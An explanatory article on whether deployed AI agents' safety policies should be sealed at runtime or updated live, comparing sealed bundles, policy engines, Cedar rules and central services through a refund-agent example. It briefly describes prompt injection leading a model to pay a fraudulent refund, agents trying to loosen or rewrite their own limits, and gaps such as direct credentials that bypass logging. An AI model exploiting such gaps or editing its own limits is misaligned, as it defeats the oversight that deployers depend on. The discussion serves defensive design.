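# Should the safety policies of deployed AI agents be immutable at runtime?

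## What an agent's safety policy is, and what it means to fix it at runtime

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act on other systems as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write software, file expenses and deal with customers. An agent that can move money or delete files can do so wrongly, so the company that deploys one sets rules for which tools it may use, which data it may read, when it must ask a person first, and what the system records. These rules and settings make up the agent's safety policy. Engineers disagree about whether anybody should be able to change them while the agent is running, partly because people use "immutable" to mean at least four different things.

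### From the model's request to the action

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The model does the planning. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes an example from the documentation of Anthropic's programming agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Definitions of the harness vary. Anthropic's post uses the word for the instructions and guardrails the model works under and counts the tools separately, while United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* includes whatever turns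 the model's output into tool calls, memory updates and approvals. The broader definition suits a discussion of who controls an action.

The model never runs anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer gives the model a list of tools and their input formats, and the model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The developer's code runs the operation and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, usually before the developer's code receives any response, so a check in that code normally comes too late to stop them.

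Suppose a shop deploys an agent to answer its customers. The policy lets the agent read the current customer's record, but no other customer's, and issue refunds of up to $100. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The harness sends the model this message and the list of tools. The model requests the customer's record, and the harness looks it up and returns the order, which shows the kettle and its price. The model then requests a $60 refund. The harness stops this request at an enforcement point, where an action is held until it is allowed or denied. A separate program compares the amount with the $100 limit and returns "allow". The harness then calls the payment system and passes the confirmation to the model, which writes the customer a reply. If the model had requested $250, the program would have returned "deny", and the harness would have given the model the refusal as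 the result of its request, without calling the payment system. The model could then have handed the case to a member of staff.

### Where the settings sit

The shop can put its $100 limit in several places, and they differ in what acts on it.

Training sets the earliest part of an agent's safety policy. Anthropic puts Claude through ambiguous situations in training and reinforces the choice to pause and ask, which gives the model a general habit of caution but not specific rules such as a shop's refund limit. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that training alone cannot make agents safe once they execute code and modify databases, and that the harness has to enforce the limits.

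The shop can write "never refund more than $100" in the system prompt, the text that a deployer places ahead of every conversation. It can also write the rule in an instruction file, which the harness loads when the agent starts. The model reads the rule in either place and usually follows it, but rules in prompts carry no guarantee of enforcement, as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

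Permission files can sit in the same folder as instruction files and look much like them, but a program, not the model, applies them. In Claude Code, a permission file specifies which actions the harness allows, which it must ask the user about and which it denies. The harness checks deny rules first and allow rules last, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instruction files shape what the model attempts, and only permission rules change what the harness lets through.

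Input and output filters check messages going to the model or back to the customer. A filter could block a reply that promises $900, but it would not block the payment unless the shop also set it to check the arguments of tool calls.

A policy engine is a program outside the model that takes a proposed action and returns allow or deny. The Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets one up for a refund tool. A gateway outside the agent's code intercepts every tool call, and the engine denies any call that no rule permits. The tutorial's rule permits refunds below $1,000, so a test request for $500 passes and one for $2,000 fails.

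The sandbox is the closed-off environment where the agent's processes run, and its settings determine which files and network addresses they can reach. The shop might let its agent reach only the customer database and the payment service. But a sandbox does not necessarily check transaction amounts. By default, NVIDIA's sandbox system, OpenShell, checks the address and port of a permitted connection and the program that opened it, but not its contents, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

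Monitoring records what the agent did and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A single word in a file can determine whether a system only monitors violations or also blocks them. When an operator turns on inspection of individual requests in OpenShell, the default mode is "audit", which logs violations but still forwards the traffic. The operator has to change the mode to "enforce" to block it.

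Most deployed agents use several of these at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) looked at 21 production agent systems and found that 16 let people configure the agent's scope, 15 ask for approval during the work and 14 accept written policies. Copies of the same rule can therefore differ. For example, the shop's prompt may still contain the $100 figure after somebody has changed it in the policy engine.

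### When the limit becomes $1,000

Suppose somebody raises the limit from $100 to $1,000. Everything else works as before. A customer claims that the broken kettle cost $900, or hides an instruction to refund that amount in an attached document, and the misled model requests a $900 refund. The engine compares 900 with 1,000 and returns "allow", the harness pays, and the log records a permitted refund. The model might still have declined, since the order shows a price of $60, but no check outside the model would now block the refund. The new limit raises the most the shop could lose on fifty mistaken refunds from $5,000 to $50,000.

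A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system exposed or broken even though the software works as written. The *misconfiguration* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines it as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. Small misconfigurations are easy to write. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language of AWS's rules, starts from a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" but gives a rule that permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

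The same edit from $100 to $1,000 can also be correct. If the shop recalls an $800 oven, the old limit makes every owner wait for human staff, and raising it fixes that. The policy engine cannot distinguish the two cases because the number is the same in both.

### Build time, runtime and drift

When software can be changed depends on how it is built and deployed. *V. Build, release, run*, part of the Twelve-Factor App guidelines for web software, separates three stages. Developers first turn source code into an executable bundle. They then combine the bundle with the settings for a particular deployment to make a release. At runtime, the release executes. Under these guidelines, developers don't alter an existing release. They make each change in a new release with its own identifier, and operators can return to an earlier release if the new one fails. According to *Software Engineering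 for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, an agent's release may include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as code.

The refund limit can be set at any of these stages. A developer can write 100 into the code, the release can include it as a setting, or a server can supply it while the agent runs. The shop can change the limit without changing the release only if the server supplies it.

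Drift is a growing difference between the approved settings and those in force. The Center for Internet Security's *Avoid Configuration Drift Through Effective Monitoring* traces it to everyday causes such as software updates, ad hoc decisions and users who change settings, often under deadline. In the shop, a supervisor might raise the limit for one customer and forget to lower it, so the engine applies $1,000 while the approved file still has $100. Drift and misconfiguration often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a reviewer overlooks an extra zero and approves a limit of $1,000, the limit is misconfigured but hasn't drifted, because the setting in force matches the approved one.

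An agent's behavior can also drift while its settings stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent that retains information across sessions may stop behaving as it did when its developers approved it. Making the policy immutable keeps the agent's limits constant but does not directly prevent this drift.

### Four meanings of "immutable"

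Often "immutable" means only that the agent cannot edit its own policy. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies this rule to skills, the packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs. The agent cannot alter a loaded skill for the rest of the session. Any attempt to do so is logged and sent to a human for a decision. If the human approves the change, the result is a new skill that must be verified before the next session. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds a way to detect self-modification. At the start of each task, the policy engine computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's definition and compares it with the registered hash. People can still change the policy under either scheme.

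A stricter meaning is that nobody, human or machine, can edit the policy in the running system. Some of OpenShell's controls are immutable in this sense. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the limits on files and processes lock when the sandbox starts, and to change them an operator must destroy the sandbox and create another. Claude Code's permission rules are not, since a user can edit them mid-session and the harness applies the edit from the next tool call. A lock of this kind restricts when and how the policy can change, but it doesn't ensure that the new policy is good, because an operator can rebuild a sandbox in a minute with a careless file that no colleague has read.

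Other people use "immutable" to describe a procedure in which the policy changes only when a reviewed version replaces it. In the simplest form, described in NVIDIA's *How do I define an AI agent's security policy in a file*, the whole policy is one file and the security team approves each change before it goes live. hoop.dev, which sells software that controls agents' access to data, says a guardrail is not immutable if somebody can adjust it in production without a code review. That doesn't rule out a reviewed change to an agent that is already running, and at least one system works that way. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), operators edit a draft while the system enforces a frozen copy. A new copy must pass tests and human review, and then goes out as configuration, without redeploying the software that serves the agent.

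Taken literally, "immutable" means that nobody can ever change the policy. Few if any people defend this view, because the shop could then never correct a limit of $1,000. Awesome Copilot, a public collection of guidance for users of GitHub's coding assistant, lists hardcoded policy rules among common mistakes. In these products, the closest thing to a literally immutable policy is a handful of network addresses that OpenShell always blocks and no user setting can open, and NVIDIA could still change that list in a new version.

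The same list of mistakes includes letting agents modify their own governance, and most people in the dispute agree that this is a mistake. *Exo* (2026) is a partial exception. It describes a system meant to improve itself while it runs, and it uses "policy" to include harness code, prompts, configuration and skills. Most of these concern how the agent does its job rather than what it may do, but the system could also revise a refund limit stored among those files.

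The main dispute is over whether an authorized person may change the limits on agents already at work, and whether a proper review has to end in a new deployment. Advocates of "immutable at runtime" use the term to mean that nobody edits the policy in the running system and that a change takes a new reviewed version, which replaces the old one. This combines two of the meanings above, and the term has the same meaning in the rest of this discussion.

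### Three positions and five points of difference

Advocates of an immutable policy think operators should change it only by deploying a new version of the agent, just as engineers who practice immutable infrastructure replace a server instead of modifying it. Advocates of live updates want the policy kept in a central service, where one change takes effect on every running agent at once. Others want to keep a core set of limits fixed while the agent runs and let operators adjust the rest.

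Some products take each position or come close to it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, supports a central service from the company Galileo that checks each step against rules on a server. Galileo argues that when fifty agents carry their rules in their own code, one policy change requires fifty engineering tickets. OpenShell locks file and process limits but allows network rules to change. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a design in which every change takes effect at runtime. One authorized person can lower a ceiling immediately, but raising it requires two signatures beforehand.

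The positions differ on five points. The first is how settings go wrong. Sealing the policy prevents hurried edits to live systems but preserves mistakes that reviewers miss until the next release, so its value depends partly on which causes more bad limits. The second is speed, since a channel that can correct a mistaken $1,000 limit everywhere within seconds can spread one just as fast. The third is whether the policy is kept in the prompt, in a file the agent can reach or in an engine outside the agent, and whether a rule kept there binds the agent at all. The fourth is who may change the policy, whether the agent, a shift supervisor, the security team or the vendor, and how many signatures a change needs. The fifth is detection. Any difference from the approved version of a sealed policy is a warning sign, but a live policy differs from it every day, so someone has to be able to tell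 the supervisor's authorized change from an intruder's.

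## The case for changing a policy only by redeploying the agent

The idea of changing an agent's policy only by redeploying the agent comes from people who ran web servers in the early 2010s. Engineers changed the servers by hand, usually for a good reason, and after a few years nobody knew exactly what was on each machine.

### From repaired servers to replaced ones

Chad Fowler's *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013) describes how servers that are modified while in use become hard to maintain. During an outage, an engineer edits a configuration file to get a server working again, meaning to add the fix to the official configuration later. Scheduled jobs appear that only one person knows about. Eventually the team is afraid to change or replace the server because nobody can list everything that makes it work. Fowler's company, 6Wunderkinder, had begun to build a new server for every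 upgrade and discard the old one. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits Fowler's essay with the term "immutable infrastructure".

Fowler took the idea from functional programming, a style in which a program never alters a piece of data after creating it and makes a new piece instead. One part of the program can then use a value without the risk that another part will change it. The same risk applies to the refund agent. If somebody changes the limit halfway through a conversation, the agent applies different rules to two steps of the same refund.

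*Immutable Server* (2013), a note that the software developer Martin Fowler published ten days before the essay, gives a more technical reason. Many teams already used tools such as Puppet and Chef, which repeatedly bring a running server back to a written specification. But no specification covers a whole server, and the parts it omits can drift. Rebuilding the server from a base image, a saved copy of a complete system, resets everything. A team that frequently rebuilds its servers has little reason to adjust them while they are running, and any such change adds risk. The team can instead change the image, test it and replace the servers.

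Tkachenko's *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* gives the time each deployment step took at the clothing company Stitch Fix. Packaging the code took 3 to 4 minutes, building the image 7 to 12, and starting the new servers 5 to 10, so even a one-line correction took 15 to 26 minutes. The old servers kept working until the new ones passed a health check. Tkachenko admits that the process is slow and rigid, but values having exactly the same image in testing and in production.

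Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, made the replaceable unit smaller. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, replaces groups of them called pods but reuses the machines underneath. *i2kit* (2018) therefore calls this approach "semi-immutable".

Settings were harder to fix in place than programs. Kubernetes keeps them in objects called ConfigMaps, which pods usually read as files. According to Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-1412* (2019), an edit to a ConfigMap reaches every running pod that uses it within about a minute, so one bad edit can break a whole application. The proposal added an option to mark a ConfigMap as immutable. Once an operator sets the mark, nobody can remove it or edit the contents, and the only way to make a change is to delete and re-create the ConfigMap, according to Kubernetes' *ConfigMaps* documentation. A read-only mount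 is a weaker protection, because it prevents the program inside the pod from writing to the file but still lets Kubernetes update the file from outside. A team that wants to seal a policy needs both the immutable mark and the read-only mount.

### A sealed policy for the refund agent

Suppose the shop adopts this design and wants to raise its refund limit from $100 to $150. The policy is a file in a repository, the versioned store where the team keeps its code. A developer edits the number and a colleague reads the change. hoop.dev's *Guardrails Immutability* gives the principle that a rule doesn't exist if it isn't in the code history.

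Next, the shop runs automated tests to check that the policy engine allows refunds of $60 and $150, and denies a refund of $151 and any request for another customer's record. The shop also has to test the model, because a small change to a prompt can alter its behavior in ways that a reviewer would miss. Anthropic's *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that sorts support tickets. The first version sorts 19 of 20 test tickets correctly. A manager then adds a rule that sends anything about API usage to the platform team, and the score on billing tickets falls from four out of five to two, because customers with billing problems mention their usage too. Five tickets are too few to measure much, but most reviewers would probably have approved that rule.

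When the tests pass, the build system packs the policy files into a bundle and signs it with a private key. Open Policy Agent, a policy engine, supports this. The signed part of the bundle lists every file with its hash, according to ManKier's *opa-sign* manual page. The engine has only the matching public key, with which it can check a signature but not make one. Before using the bundle, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. Changing 150 to 1500 in a file would change its hash, so the file would fail the check.

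Kubewarden, a policy system described in SUSE's *Secure supply chain*, lets several people sign the same policy, so a shop could require signatures from both the author and the reviewer. The signatures would show who released the file, but they wouldn't be evidence that $150 is a sensible limit.

The shop then starts new copies of the agent and its policy engine, with the bundle on a read-only mount, and assigns each conversation to one version. Commercial platforms already work much like this. AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* describes immutable versions that each contain the agent's model, prompt, tools, memory, limits and environment. The production endpoint, the address that the shop's website calls, stays on one version until somebody moves it. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes an editable copy for development and fixed copies for production.

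The shop sends a small share of conversations to the new version first. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* suggests 5 to 10 percent. If refunds go wrong, the shop returns to an earlier version, but not necessarily the one just before, because that may be only an hour old and unproven. AWS recommends marking a known-good version in advance, being able to restore it in under five minutes, and rehearsing the rollback every quarter.

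Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, add a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt includes the version and hash of the policy that applied, so an auditor can later retrieve that policy and repeat the decision. They describe the design and a benchmark for it but report no results. *KYA* (2026) describes Aegis, a system that combines an "Immutable Ethics Policy Layer" with cryptographic proof that the system enforced the policy. Checking a proof takes a median of 238 milliseconds.

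### How well the arguments hold

Supporters of this design say that the operator runs exactly what it tested. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, Mitchell Hashimoto, the head of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, compares a sealed server to a compiled program. Source code that builds today may fail to build next month because a library has changed, while a compiled program already contains what it needs. Mark Burgess, who founded the company behind the configuration tool CFEngine, objects in the same discussion that a machine's state also depends on everything that happens after it starts.

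Burgess's objection applies even more to agents than to servers, because customers' messages, attached documents and the agent's memories of earlier conversations all arrive after testing. The seal ensures that the engine applies the limit the shop tested, but not that the model will request the same refunds as it did in the tests. The seal also doesn't cover settings that come from elsewhere. *Immutable Server* accepts that a new server may read some values from a central registry, and advises teams to keep these few and test changes to them. If the refund limit is one of those values, it can still change while the agent is running.

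Another argument is that a compromised agent can't edit a policy that is fixed at runtime. Attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists code repositories, their change histories and the agent's own instruction files among the places they use. An agent misled this way might try to loosen its own limits, but it can't change the locked file rules in NVIDIA's OpenShell.

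Much of this protection comes from keeping the policy out of the agent's reach, which a central policy service can also do. The seal adds protection against people, because neither an intruder with a supervisor's password nor a supervisor in a hurry has a command to raise the limit on agents that are already running.

But they may be able to switch the shop to another version. Nowicki warns that on Anthropic's platform, any key in the workspace can create a new version of an agent without approval, and programs that don't specify a version number start using it in their next session. AWS also moves its default endpoint to the newest version automatically. The limit can therefore go from $100 to $1,000 even though every version is immutable. Nowicki recommends that production programs specify an exact version and that the team review any change to that number. The shop must also protect its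 repository and its signing keys, which Kaul and colleagues assume nobody has stolen. A refund agent needs no access to the repository, but a programming agent may work there and could propose a change to its own policy. The main safeguard would then be the human reviewer.

Sealing the policy also helps with record-keeping, because every change creates a new version. But live policies can have version histories too. NVIDIA gives OpenShell's live network policy a version and a hash. Either kind of history can omit the reasons for a change. Burgess complains that prepackaged images leave the reasons for decisions in the heads of the people who made them. AWS asks teams to attach an author, a description and test results to each version, which would help someone later understand why the limit is $150.

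Rollback is the argument with the most practical experience behind it. Hashimoto says it saved his company from serious problems a few times. In Nowicki's tutorial, going back to the first version restores the billing score to four out of five without a new deployment. However, restoring the $100 limit doesn't recover a $900 refund the shop has already paid. A live service that keeps old versions can also restore them just as easily. For rollback, as for records, the sealed design is clearly better than editing machines by hand, but its advantage over a well-run central service is much smaller.

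### Evidence on failures and recovery

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of immutable and editable deployment, for servers or for agents. Chad Fowler wrote that programmers' belief in immutable data rested on "informal empirical evidence". O'Reilly lists fewer failures and less drift among the benefits of immutable infrastructure but gives no figures. In *The Making of Cloud Applications* (2014), an interview study, four developers described using immutable infrastructure. One team had stopped putting login keys on its servers, which made the servers impossible to change. The interviews show that developers found the practice workable, but not how often their systems failed.

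The Kubernetes project tested the performance of immutable ConfigMaps. Before it introduced them, 10 percent of the pods in its scalability tests used a ConfigMap. Afterwards, every pod could use one, provided that the other 90 percent used immutable ones. The project reported no figures on the outages that the feature was also supposed to prevent.

The closest statistics come from Puppet and DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report*, a survey of organizations that develop and run software. High performers deployed 200 times as often as low performers, recovered from failures 24 times faster, and had a change failure rate one-third as high. The two groups surely differed in much besides how they changed their servers, so the survey can't isolate the effect of immutability. But it suggests that frequent deployment and reliability can go together, which helps the case for redeploying. A company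 that already deploys several times a day loses little by redeploying its agent to change a refund limit.

### When the sealed rule is wrong

If a policy can't be changed while an agent is running, any mistakes in it remain until the agent is redeployed. Suppose the $1,000 limit passes review, and a supervisor notices $900 refunds going out but has no way to lower the limit. Kubernetes acknowledges in its own proposal that operators who mark a critical setting as immutable may be unable to update it when they need to. In the InfoQ discussion, Burgess asks whether anyone would buy a new car because of a flat tire. For an agent, the problem is more than an inconvenience, because people rely on being able to correct a system that is doing harm.

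The best reply is that the shop can lock the policy at runtime and still be able to turn the agent off. The supervisor can stop the agent, and staff can handle refunds by hand while the team restores the last good version. If the limit is too low, as in the oven recall, the agent can keep running while staff approve the larger refunds. This works only if the shop has a stop control outside the policy and enough people to take over. Stopping the agent also delays every $20 refund, and some agents do work that no staff could take over at short notice.

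In the InfoQ discussion, Chad Fowler offers a compromise in which engineers may repair a running server in an emergency, but the server must then be replaced. His team had done this by hand and planned to automate it, though he called it "an ugly optimization". In the shop, the supervisor could lower the limit at once, and a reviewed version would soon replace the altered one. People can still correct the agent, but the policy is no longer strictly immutable at runtime. Whether the shop needs the exception depends on how much harm the agent can do in the minutes a redeployment takes.

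A sealed rule can also be wrong because nobody could have written the right one in advance. *Sapien* (2026) points out that sending money may be appropriate when a user has asked an assistant to issue refunds, but is theft when the user has asked for a summary of an inbox. A fixed policy has to permit the payment in both cases or in neither. *Sapien* instead proposes generating a policy for each task from the user's request. The refund agent largely avoids the problem because it has only one job. For a general-purpose assistant, a sealed policy can set outer limits, but another mechanism has to determine what is appropriate within them.

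### Sessions that keep an old policy

Another problem with assigning each conversation to one version is that corrections don't reach conversations already under way. If the shop corrects the $1,000 limit at 9:10, a conversation that began at 9:00 still has the old limit. Similarly, pods keep their copy of an immutable ConfigMap even after an operator deletes it, so Kubernetes recommends re-creating the pods. On AWS re:Post, a question-and-answer site, one user asked how to delete old AgentCore versions or at least stop using them. According to the answers, an update sends new sessions to the latest version, but AWS deliberately lets old versions coexist with it.

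Engineers have found several ways to limit the delay. Agilicus' *Helm, Kubernetes, and the immutable configMap… a design pattern* puts a hash of the settings into the pod template, so Kubernetes replaces the pods whenever the settings change. For agents that run for months, Kaul and colleagues have the owner grant a long-term authorization that can't be used to act directly. At the start of each work cycle, the system uses it to issue a short-lived credential containing the hash of the current policy. An agent that wakes every hour to process refunds would pick up a new limit at its next cycle, without anyone authorizing it again.

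The shop could also end the old sessions. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes this approach for rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session, such as a cap on total refunds. When an operator adds or updates one of these rules, AWS invalidates the active sessions. The next request in each session fails, and the caller has to start a new session. AWS does this because a history collected under the old rules no longer matches the new ones.

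But the new session starts with an empty history. If the cap is $100 per session and a customer has already received $80, the restart lets the agent refund that customer another $100. The shop can prevent this by keeping the running total in the customer's record. It can also end every session within thirty minutes, so that no conversation uses an old limit for longer than that after the new version takes over. The shop then has to cut conversations short only when a correction can't wait.

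## The case for a central policy that can change while agents run

The shop has to choose between outdated limits and interrupted conversations only because each conversation keeps its own copy of the policy. If every agent checked one central service before each refund, a correction made at 9:10 would also apply to a conversation that began at 9:00. Advocates of live updates want to keep the policy in such a service, outside the agents.

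AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* accepts that checks in each tool's code are more robust than a prompt. But a company with many tools may struggle to find all these checks, let alone change them together.

### Rules that a separate program evaluates

Ordinary business software had this problem long before AI agents. A company's payroll, reporting and email programs might each contain a line of code that let managers see salaries, and somebody had to find and edit all three to change the rule. Policy-as-code moves such rules into machine-readable files. The team tests the files and keeps them under version control, and a separate program evaluates them.

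XACML, an access-control standard from the 2000s, calls the engine the "policy decision point" and the place where the action waits the "policy enforcement point". tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents* applies the same split to agents and has the harness send the engine the user's identity with each tool call.

The signed bundle in the sealed design is also policy-as-code, but advocates of live updates would let the engine load new rules while the agents keep working. Cloud permissions already work this way. AWS's permission system, IAM, checks each request against the current permissions, so an administrator can withdraw a permission without redeploying the programs that used it.

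Kubernetes admission control is a partial precedent. When somebody asks Kubernetes to create a pod, it can first send the request to an outside program, which might reject a pod that would run with administrator rights. Many teams use Open Policy Agent (OPA) for this. Admission control checks a pod only when somebody creates or changes it, so a new rule doesn't stop pods that are already running. An agent is easier to govern in this respect because each tool call is a new request, so the policy engine can apply a new rule to the next call.

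OPA's rules are written in Rego, a language that can combine a request with other data, such as a customer's order history. According to tianpan.co, Rego takes time to learn. It also doesn't refuse requests by default, so whoever writes the rules normally adds a line that makes the answer "false" unless some rule makes it true. Cedar, AWS's open-source language, is narrower. It has only permit and forbid rules, refuses requests by default, and leaves out loops and regular expressions. *Cedar* (2024) found that the language performs far better than Rego, and that its restrictions let a program work out exactly which requests a set of rules permits.

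### The refund rule in Cedar

The shop's $100 limit takes one Cedar rule. Suppose the shop has also noticed that fraudsters ask for refunds on gift cards, which are hard to trace, and adds a second rule to block them:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
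  resource
)
when { context.input.payout == "gift_card" };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool call, and the resource is the gateway that leads to the tool. Since the rules don't restrict the principal or the resource, they apply to every user and gateway. The "when" clauses test the arguments in the model's request. The amounts are in whole dollars because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. A shop that refunds fractions of a dollar could count in cents or use Cedar's decimal type.

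The customer with the broken kettle asks for $60 back on a bank card. The forbid rule doesn't match, because the payout isn't a gift card. The permit rule matches, because 60 is no more than 100, so Cedar returns "allow".

Another customer asks for a $250 refund on a bank card. Neither rule matches, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, which is called default deny. If the shop forgets to write a rule for some kind of refund, the agent can't pay it.

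A third customer asks for $60 on a gift card. Both rules match, and Cedar denies the request because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. The order of the rules in the file makes no difference. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar has all three properties, and IAM has them too.

Forbid rules override permit rules so that one team can set a limit without reading other teams' rules. The fraud team can block gift-card refunds even if the sales team later writes a generous permit rule for loyal customers. In an emergency, a supervisor can stop all refunds by adding a forbid rule with no "when" clause.

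Cedar's treatment of errors is less cautious. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. If a permit rule fails, Cedar will probably refuse a request it should have allowed. But if a request has no payout field, the gift-card rule fails, Cedar ignores it, and the permit rule lets a $60 refund through. AWS tries to catch such mistakes early by checking new rules against the inputs that each tool declares.

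A rule is also only as reliable as the facts it receives. The model supplies both the amount and the payout, but the payment tool acts on the same values the rule checks, so a model that writes 60 can't cause a payment of 900. But one of AWS's examples blocks refunds more than 90 days after an order date taken from the tool call, where a misled model could supply a false date. The shop would do better to use the date in its own records. In another example, AWS takes the customer's loyalty tier from the login token, which the model can't alter.

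### Products that apply these rules to agents

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of AgentCore Policy in March, after a three-month preview. In this system, which AWS's refund tutorial also uses, a gateway checks every tool call with the policy engine. The gateway also leaves out of the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny, which hides the tool's existence from the model.

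In June 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft accepts that OPA and Cedar are mature and give consistent answers, but objects that they have no model of an agent's loop. They don't specify when the harness should consult them, what it should tell them about the session, or how it should carry out their answer. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a Slack credential to post a meeting summary, but not after it has read a confidential document. A rule based only on the credential and the destination gives the same answer in both cases.

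The specification therefore defines eight checkpoints: when the agent starts and stops, when it receives input and delivers output, and before and after each call to the model or a tool. At each one, the harness sends a snapshot of the session, which can include earlier tool calls and labels such as "confidential". A Rego or Cedar rule evaluates the snapshot and returns a verdict, such as allowing the action, denying it or asking a person. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the software that evaluates the rule keeps no memory that could influence later verdicts, so the harness has to keep a record of what the agent has read. If the harness leaves a confidential document out of the snapshot, the rule can't take that document into account.

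AWS has since answered part of Microsoft's objection with temporal policies, which take a session's history into account. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS post from August, describes them. AWS writes these rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, and the engine records the history itself. With Dogwood, the shop could permit refunds above $100 only if somebody had approved the same refund within the past hour.

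Galileo's Agent Control, the central service for Strands agents, can correct an agent as well as block it. In a demonstration by Strands Agents, a bank's agent drafts an email that contains a customer's full account number. A "steer" rule returns the draft with an instruction to show only the last four digits, and the model tries again. A "deny" rule blocks the email tool if the message contains passwords or similar credentials.

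### How an update reaches running agents

An operator changes a rule in AgentCore by sending an update command to the policy engine. The change takes effect "within a few seconds", according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. During that time, a few refunds could still go through under the old limit.

With Agent Control, an operator edits a rule through a web page or a programming interface, and the agents fetch their assigned rules from the server while they run. Strands Agents does not specify how often they do this. An agent that checks every 30 seconds, for example, can use an old rule for up to 30 seconds. Diagrid's *Does Catalyst support dynamic tool authorization policies for MCP?* describes a product that avoids this delay by evaluating the current policy on every call.

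Microsoft's specification leaves the delay in updating rules to the company that deploys it. In Microsoft's examples, each agent program loads its rules from a local file, so the rules are central only in that one team writes them. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives several ways to replace the rules without restarting the agent. A program can reload its policy folder on command, or an OPA server can pick up new rules automatically. A company that uses Kubernetes can edit a ConfigMap, which supplies the rules to a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the agent. The FAQ answer gives no times, but Kubernetes' figure suggests the edited file would take up to about a minute to arrive.

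All of these are much faster than the 15 to 26 minutes that Stitch Fix needed to replace its servers, though a team that uses containers could also redeploy in less time. But a good change also takes time to test. AgentCore lets operators run a new rule in a log-only mode, where the engine evaluates real requests without enforcing the rule and counts how many decisions it would have changed. For filters that score how harmful a message is, AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of traffic before choosing a threshold. The shop could stop all refunds within seconds, but it would need far longer to find out whether $150 is a better limit than $100.

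### What the shop gains

Speed matters most when something has gone wrong. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* calls it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline because of one faulty feature, and lists having to redeploy to disable a feature as a common mistake. This is a good argument against relying on turning the agent off, as a shop with a sealed policy might. With a central policy, the supervisor can block only refunds, and the agent can still tell customers where their parcels are.

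If the agents pay one mistaken $900 refund every minute, a 20-minute redeployment costs the shop $18,000. A ten-second update costs it at most one more refund. But if nobody notices the problem for five hours, the shop has already lost $270,000, and the update method makes little difference to the total.

A fast change can also take effect while an agent is in the middle of a job. The agent might promise a customer a $90 refund at 9:09, lose its permission at 9:10 and have the refund denied at 9:11. Chad Fowler wanted to avoid this kind of inconsistency by using data that never changes. AWS advises teams to define and test a fallback for every feature they may turn off, and to tell users when a feature is unavailable. For refunds, the fallback could be to pass the case to a member of staff.

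A central policy also gives auditors one place to look. In an example from tianpan.co, a regulator asks a company to prove that its support agent didn't open a certain customer's billing record on March 14. If the rule was only in the prompt, the company can show what the agent did but has no record that anything checked it. A policy engine can log each request with the user, the tool, the decision and the version of the rules. The log also separates the engine's refusals from the model's. The customer may see "I cannot help with that" either way, but only the engine's refusal is evidence that the company's rule worked.

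The log covers only the calls that reach the engine. If the agent also has a password for the payment system and can use it directly, a refund made that way leaves no entry. A live policy also needs careful version records, because the limit at 9:09 may differ from the limit at 9:11. *Hot reload*, Cisco's guide to updating rules in its agent security tool DefenseClaw, notes that the tool has no command for viewing or restoring old policies, and tells operators to keep the files in version control.

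A central engine can also analyze a change before it takes effect. In one of AWS's examples, a rule gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old rule denied, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis tool compares the two versions and reports that the new one is "more permissive".

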